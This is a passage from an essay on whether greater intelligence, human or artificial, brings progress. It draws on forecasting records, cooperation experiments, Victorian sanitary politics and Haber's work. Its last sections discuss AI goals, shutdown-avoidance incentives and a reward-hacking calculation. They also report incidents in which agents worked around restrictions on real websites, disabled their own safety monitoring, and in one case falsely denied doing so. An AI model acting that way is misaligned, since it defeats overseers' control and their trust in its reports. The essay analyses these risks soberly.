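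Kapoor and his co-authors also see a growing gap between AI's performance on easily verified tasks and on open-ended ones. When they had leading AI agents do open-ended AI research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the resulting papers. The Remote Labor Index suggests that such a gap can narrow quickly, but freelance projects come with a description of what the client wants, while researchers have to decide what is worth finding out.

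### What forecasters got wrong

Predictions that AI will soon run into limits have a poor recent record. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with what happened over 18 months. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but also underestimated it, while the heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic.

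AI's progress in mathematics surprised people most. In a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, the median guess was that AI would solve a Millennium Problem-level problem in about 2054. The Riemann hypothesis is one of the Millennium Problems, so the median was about 28 years too late. Todd, who was more optimistic than most, had given AI a 7% chance of solving a problem at that level by the end of 2027. He had also forecast that AI would score 32% on the FrontierMath test by the end of 2026, and it reached 94% by September.

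Todd says he made his mistakes because he assumed AI progress, which had sped up in 2024, would partly slow down again, and because he misjudged how test scores rise. A model that improves from 2% to 4% has doubled its score, so a similar improvement later may take it from 10% to 20% rather than to 12%.

The forecasters did much better on the wider economy. Most of them, including Todd, expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and there hasn't been one. But they underestimated AI companies' sales. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach combined sales of $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, and the two companies passed $100 billion in July. That is still only about 0.3% of American GDP.

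Forecasters were wrong about how fast AI would improve and roughly right about how little the economy would change. Kapoor and his co-authors would expect this pattern, but it would also appear in the early part of a much faster change. Most of the abilities that surprised forecasters are less than two years old, so even a firm that wanted to reorganise around them would hardly have had time.

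## Cooperation, government and whose goals intelligence serves

A firm can reorganise itself, but households must cooperate to build a city's sewers, and countries must cooperate to end an arms race. Much of the progress in health came when many people agreed to pay for something or to follow a rule. If more intelligent people are better at making and keeping such agreements, intelligence could bring progress even without new inventions.

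### Test scores and cooperation

Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos (2016), in *Intelligence, Personality and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, tested this in experiments with 792 people, mostly students at the University of Warwick. Participants first took a test of abstract reasoning. In the main experiment, the economists then put higher and lower scorers in separate sessions, without telling them why. Two days after the test, each group spent 45 minutes playing a game for money.

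The game was the *prisoner's dilemma*, in which two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. These are one player's earnings in a round:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| You cooperate | 48 | 12 |
| You defect | 50 | 25 |

In a single round, defecting always pays more. But after each round there was a 75% chance that the same pair would play another, so a game lasted four rounds on average. Suppose your partner cooperates until you defect, and then defects for the rest of the game. If $\delta$ is the chance of another round, cooperating throughout earns on average

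$$\frac{48}{1-\delta} = 192$$

while defecting throughout earns

$$50 + \frac{25\,\delta}{1-\delta} = 125$$

Defecting therefore gains 2 points in the first round but leaves you 67 points worse off by the end.

Both groups cooperated at similar rates in their first few games. Cooperation then rose to between 80 and 90% among the higher scorers but stayed at about 40% among the lower scorers.

A good part of the gap came from what players did after both had cooperated. Lower scorers were more likely to defect at that point, gaining 2 extra points but ending a profitable arrangement. Proto and colleagues compare this to *goal neglect*, in which people can state a rule but fail to apply it. Lower scorers had these lapses only slightly more often, but the effect grew because players who met defectors became less willing to cooperate.

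The higher scorers don't seem to have been kinder. Both groups gave much the same reasons for cooperating, and both cooperated little in nearly all their sessions when the chance of another round was only 50%. Cooperating is riskier when another round is less likely. If some partners follow the strategy above and the rest always defect, cooperating first is the better choice when at least 16% of partners follow the strategy, given a 75% chance of another round. That threshold rises to 38% when the chance is 50%. The two groups also did about equally well in games where nobody could gain by breaking an agreement. So ability mattered when players had to give up a small gain now for a larger one later.

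In sessions that mixed high and low scorers, both groups cooperated more over time. Low scorers did better than they did in sessions with only other low scorers, and the mixed sessions cooperated about as much as the high-scoring ones. A group may therefore not need every member to be especially able, but this may hold only if people don't know each other's scores. In *Intelligence Disclosure and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, Lambrecht, Proto and colleagues found that revealing scores reduced cooperation because higher scorers trusted lower-scoring partners less.

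The students all attended a selective university, so the results provide little evidence about the full range of ability. The game also leaves out everyone except the players, though cooperation can harm outsiders, as when two firms cooperate to keep prices high and their customers pay more.

### Able politicians and numerate voters

Dal Bó, Finan and colleagues (2017), in *Who Becomes a Politician?*, found that male politicians in Sweden had scored higher than other men on the reasoning test Swedish men took when they enlisted. Mayors scored 0.68 standard deviations above average and members of parliament 0.84, so a typical mayor outscored about 75% of men and a typical member of parliament about 80%. Economists have often worried that politics attracts the less able, since able people can earn more elsewhere, but these results show the opposite for Sweden.

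Mayors scored the same as the heads of companies with 25 to 250 employees, though they earned much less. Family background doesn't explain most of politicians' higher scores, since elected politicians outscored their own brothers by 70% as much as they outscored the population. Their fathers' incomes were close to those of the country as a whole.

These results show whom Swedish parties and voters choose, not how well those people govern. Able leaders can also govern monstrously. In 1945 the psychologist Gustave Gilbert gave an intelligence test to the leading Nazis awaiting trial at Nuremberg. All scored above the average of 100, and Hermann Göring scored 138.

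In a democracy, voters' reasoning matters too. Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017), in *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government*, gave 1,111 American adults the results of an imaginary experiment. Some saw a table like this one, about a cream for skin rashes:

| | Rash got better | Rash got worse |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Used the cream | 223 | 75 |
| Did not use it | 107 | 21 |

The table suggests that the cream does harm, because 75% of those who used it got better, compared with 84% of those who didn't. The cream can seem to work because the biggest number in the table is for people who used it and got better. Other participants saw the same numbers presented as results for cities with and without a ban on carrying concealed handguns, where crime had gone up or down. Across all versions, 59% of people gave the wrong answer.

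People who were good with numbers did much better than others on the skin cream question. On the gun ban question, they did much better only when the right answer suited their politics. Highly numerate people were 45 percentage points more likely to answer correctly if the data supported their side than if it contradicted it. Among less numerate people, the gap was 25 points.

Kahan and colleagues explain this by noting that one voter's opinion on guns has almost no effect on the law, but a voter who disagrees with friends and coworkers may lose their trust. So it can make sense for people to use their reasoning to defend their own side's view, even though everyone is worse off when the country can't agree on the facts. This resembles the prisoner's dilemma, except that here the more able people made the problem worse.

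That last finding has mostly failed to replicate. Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023), in *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*, repeated the experiment with 2,355 Americans and five political topics. People were 9 percentage points more likely to find the right answer when it suited their politics, but numeracy helped them about equally whether or not the answer suited them. Of ten earlier attempts by other researchers listed in the paper, one reproduced the original finding, six failed to, and three had mixed results.

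The 2023 study is the better evidence because it was twice as large, the researchers published their plan in advance, and one of the original authors had agreed that the sample was representative enough. It suggests that better reasoning helps people understand political evidence but doesn't make them less partisan. Unlike voters, the forecasters in the prediction tournaments had their accuracy scored, which gave them a strong reason to overcome such bias.

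### Why towns waited for clean water

Nineteenth-century British towns are a good example of people knowing about a deadly problem and failing to act. English life expectancy barely rose between 1820 and 1870, although by the early 1840s the government was collecting death figures that showed which towns were the deadliest. Szreter argues in *Health and Wealth* that better-off townspeople were well aware of how unhealthy their towns were. Money was available too, since industry was making people rich in many of the worst towns.

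The civil servant Edwin Chadwick published a report on sanitary conditions in 1842. He wrongly believed that disease came from miasma, or foul air, but this led him to the right remedy, clean piped water and sewers. Parliament passed his Public Health Act in 1848 to get towns to build them.

Most towns resisted. Szreter writes in *Health, Economy, State and Society in Modern Britain* that small property owners refused to pay for these works, and that those who could afford it moved to the suburbs. By 1854 Chadwick's opponents had driven him out of government.

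Szreter thinks much of the trouble lay in who could vote. A reform in 1835 had put town councils in the hands of small property owners, many of them shopkeepers, who paid the local property tax. Suppose a sewer costs 1,000 pounds and is worth 3 pounds to each of a town's 1,000 families. The town as a whole would gain 2,000 pounds. But if only the 200 families who pay the tax can vote, each would pay 5 pounds for something worth 3, so they vote against it. If 400 families who rent their homes and don't pay the tax directly get the vote, the sewer wins by 400 votes to 200. (These numbers are invented, and landlords might raise the rent to recover the tax.)

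Reforms in the late 1860s gave many more working men the vote. In Birmingham, preachers were telling rich congregations that improving the city was a religious duty, and the screw manufacturer Joseph Chamberlain became mayor in 1873. Szreter's *A central role for local government?* describes how such towns made spending on improvements acceptable. They took out long loans so that future taxpayers shared the cost. They also bought or built gas, water and transport services and used the profits to pay for other services or keep taxes down.

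Between 1870 and 1905, government spending rose from 3% to 6% of national income, and local government's share of that spending rose from 32% to 51%. Local spending therefore grew from about 1% of national income to about 3%.

Aidt, Davenport and Gray (2022), in *New perspectives on the contribution of sanitary investments to mortality decline*, found that investment in sewers was associated with falling death rates in English towns after 1880. This supports Szreter's view that the spending saved lives. But his view that bad government had made towns so deadly is less secure. *Urbanization and mortality in Britain, c. 1800–50* reports that deaths between the ages of one and four rose in the 1830s in most kinds of settlement, including villages and other places that weren't large or industrial, so bad town government can't explain the wider rise.

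Widening the vote didn't always help, either. Where national reforms gave the vote to very poor citizens, towns tended to tax less and spend less on public works, perhaps because poor families found even a small rise in rent hard to bear. London also began building its great sewers before these reforms. In the hot summer of 1858, when the stench of the Thames reached its windows, Parliament passed a law that let London's public works board borrow £3 million for the sewers, which London's ratepayers had to repay.

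The delay is still hard to blame on a lack of intelligence. Better knowledge of germs would probably have strengthened the case for sewers, but the shopkeepers who voted against building them could work out how much they would have to pay.

### The premise about goals

The shopkeepers wanted low taxes and used their ability to get them. The argument from intelligence to progress therefore depends on an unstated assumption about goals. Cognitive ability helps people achieve their goals, whatever those are. The result has been human progress when they wanted things that were good for people, or when courts, voters and rivals stopped them from doing too much harm.

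The German chemist Fritz Haber shows how much the goal matters, because he applied the same training and talent to fertiliser and to poison gas. In 1909 he found a way to make ammonia from nitrogen in the air, and fertiliser made this way now helps to feed roughly half the world. In 1915 he directed the first large attack with chlorine gas, at Ypres in Belgium.

Governments have used medical knowledge both to prevent disease and to make weapons. The Soviet Union donated more than a billion doses of vaccine to the campaign that eradicated smallpox in the 1970s. According to Ken Alibek, a former senior official in its biological weapons programme, the country also produced tonnes of the virus as a weapon.

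The benefits of knowledge have so far been much larger than the harm. World life expectancy kept rising through a century that included two world wars and the invention of nuclear weapons, and this is the best argument for expecting more knowledge to be good on balance. But life expectancy reflects only the wars that happened. In 1983 a Soviet warning system wrongly reported that five American missiles were on their way, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm. If he and his superiors had believed the system, the record might look very different.

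Treaties helped cut the number of nuclear warheads in the world from about 70,000 in 1986 to about 12,000 now, so restraint can work. But the physicists who designed the warheads couldn't have brought about that restraint just by being more intelligent.

Intelligence can harm those whose goals it doesn't serve, as it has with other animals. Human intelligence and knowledge have made people the most powerful species on Earth, and most other large animals are worse off as a result. People reached New Zealand in about 1300, and within two centuries they had wiped out the moa, a group of flightless birds, some taller than a person. In 2018 Yinon Bar-On and colleagues estimated that livestock make up about 60% of the weight of all mammals, people 36%, and wild mammals only 4%. Pigs and cattle are very numerous, but how they live depends on what people want from them.

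People rarely set out to harm these animals. The moa hunters wanted food, and farmers wanted land. Human goals can also include the good of other species. Countries agreed to ban commercial whaling from 1986, and humpback whales have since recovered strongly. But the whales had no part in that decision and depended on people coming to care about them.

### The case for conditional optimism about AI

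If goals matter this much, optimism about AI has to depend on what people use it for and whether they can control it. The policy researcher Miles Brundage argued for this kind of conditional optimism in *Scaling Up Humanity*. He observed that researchers had discussed the risks of AI at length but had said little about exactly how it might benefit people in the long run.

Brundage argues that AI could get useful tasks done faster, help people and countries coordinate, and free people from work they would rather not do, but only if people first solve problems of safety and politics. This condition makes his case stronger than the simple argument that more intelligence brings more progress, but it leaves open how likely people are to solve those problems.

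Brundage presented this view at a European Parliament workshop in 2017, and STOA (2017), the parliament's panel on science and technology, summarised the replies. The statistician Olle Häggström argued that even a small and poorly understood chance of disaster deserves serious attention if the disaster would be bad enough. A 1% chance of killing eight billion people is on average as bad as the certain death of 80 million. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger wanted to replace the debate between optimists and pessimists with rational management of the risks. Neither reply contradicts Brundage, since one can expect large benefits and still think that the conditions deserve most of the attention.

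A 2024 study offers some evidence on whether AI can help people coordinate. Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a language model to help small groups in Britain find common ground on political questions, such as whether to lower the voting age. Each person wrote an opinion, the model drafted statements for the whole group, and it revised them after people criticised the drafts. Participants preferred the model's statement to a human mediator's 56% of the time, and groups were less divided afterwards.

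The human mediators were other participants, not professionals, so they were fairly easy to beat. Agreeing on a statement is also much easier than agreeing to pay for something. But the model included minority views while still reflecting the majority's, which is a large part of what a good chairperson does, and it could do this for thousands of groups at once.

The same ability can serve someone who wants to win an argument. In 2025 Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues had 19 language models discuss political issues with nearly 77,000 people in Britain. The methods that made the models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. Whether AI improves public debate will therefore depend partly on who runs the models and what the models are trained to do.

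### Systems with goals that nobody chose

People chose the goals in Haber's case and the Soviet case, but a capable AI system might pursue goals that nobody chose. Nick Bostrom argues that almost any level of ability can be combined with almost any goal, so a very capable system need not have the goals people have. He adds that systems with many different goals would have the same reasons to gain resources and avoid being switched off, because both make it easier to achieve nearly any goal.

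Developers can't simply write the right goals into a modern AI model. They train it on examples and reward behaviour that gets good scores, and good scores may not match what they want. Suppose an AI agent finishes 60% of its tasks when it respects every restriction and 90% when it works around them. If graders catch a fraction $c$ of the violations and give those attempts no credit, working around the restrictions gets an average score of

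$$0.9\,(1-c)$$

This is higher than 0.6 unless the graders catch more than a third of the violations. If they catch fewer, training will tend to reward the wrong behaviour. A more able agent might also be harder to catch, which would make the problem worse.

Two reports from October 2026 describe roughly this behaviour. In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, Anthropic reported that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most cases the model worked around a restriction when it should have stopped. In *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, ABC News reported two cases in which OpenAI's agents treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One agent then falsely denied doing so.

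Anthropic called the impact of its incidents minimal. OpenAI said its agents' behaviour might be harmless over-persistence, but that it had no satisfying explanation. Neither report shows that a model wanted power or meant harm. A simpler explanation is that the agents kept pursuing their task past limits people had set. That is still a mild form of the problem, and persistence is also part of what makes agents useful.

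An optimist can point out that people are in a much better position than the moa was, because they design AI systems, can test them before release, and can retrain them when something goes wrong. After its investigation, Anthropic suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations. Language models have also learned a lot from human writing about what people value, so they are less likely to absurdly misunderstand a request.

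These are good reasons to think the problem may be solvable. But a model can understand what people want without having learned to act on it, and an agent that falsely denies what it did makes testing less reliable. People also have to catch mistakes while they can still correct them, which gets harder if AI does more of the work, and faster than anyone can check.

Even if AI were perfectly obedient, it would matter whose orders it obeyed. Powerful people have usually needed the cooperation of many others, who could refuse. In November 1989 the officer in charge of a crossing in the Berlin Wall opened the gate to a crowd instead of holding it back. Employers have needed workers too. Chamberlain told Birmingham's businessmen that better homes and streets would make their employees more productive. If AI could do the work of both guards and employees, governments and companies would have less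 reason to care what people wanted, so laws and elections would have to do more to restrain them.
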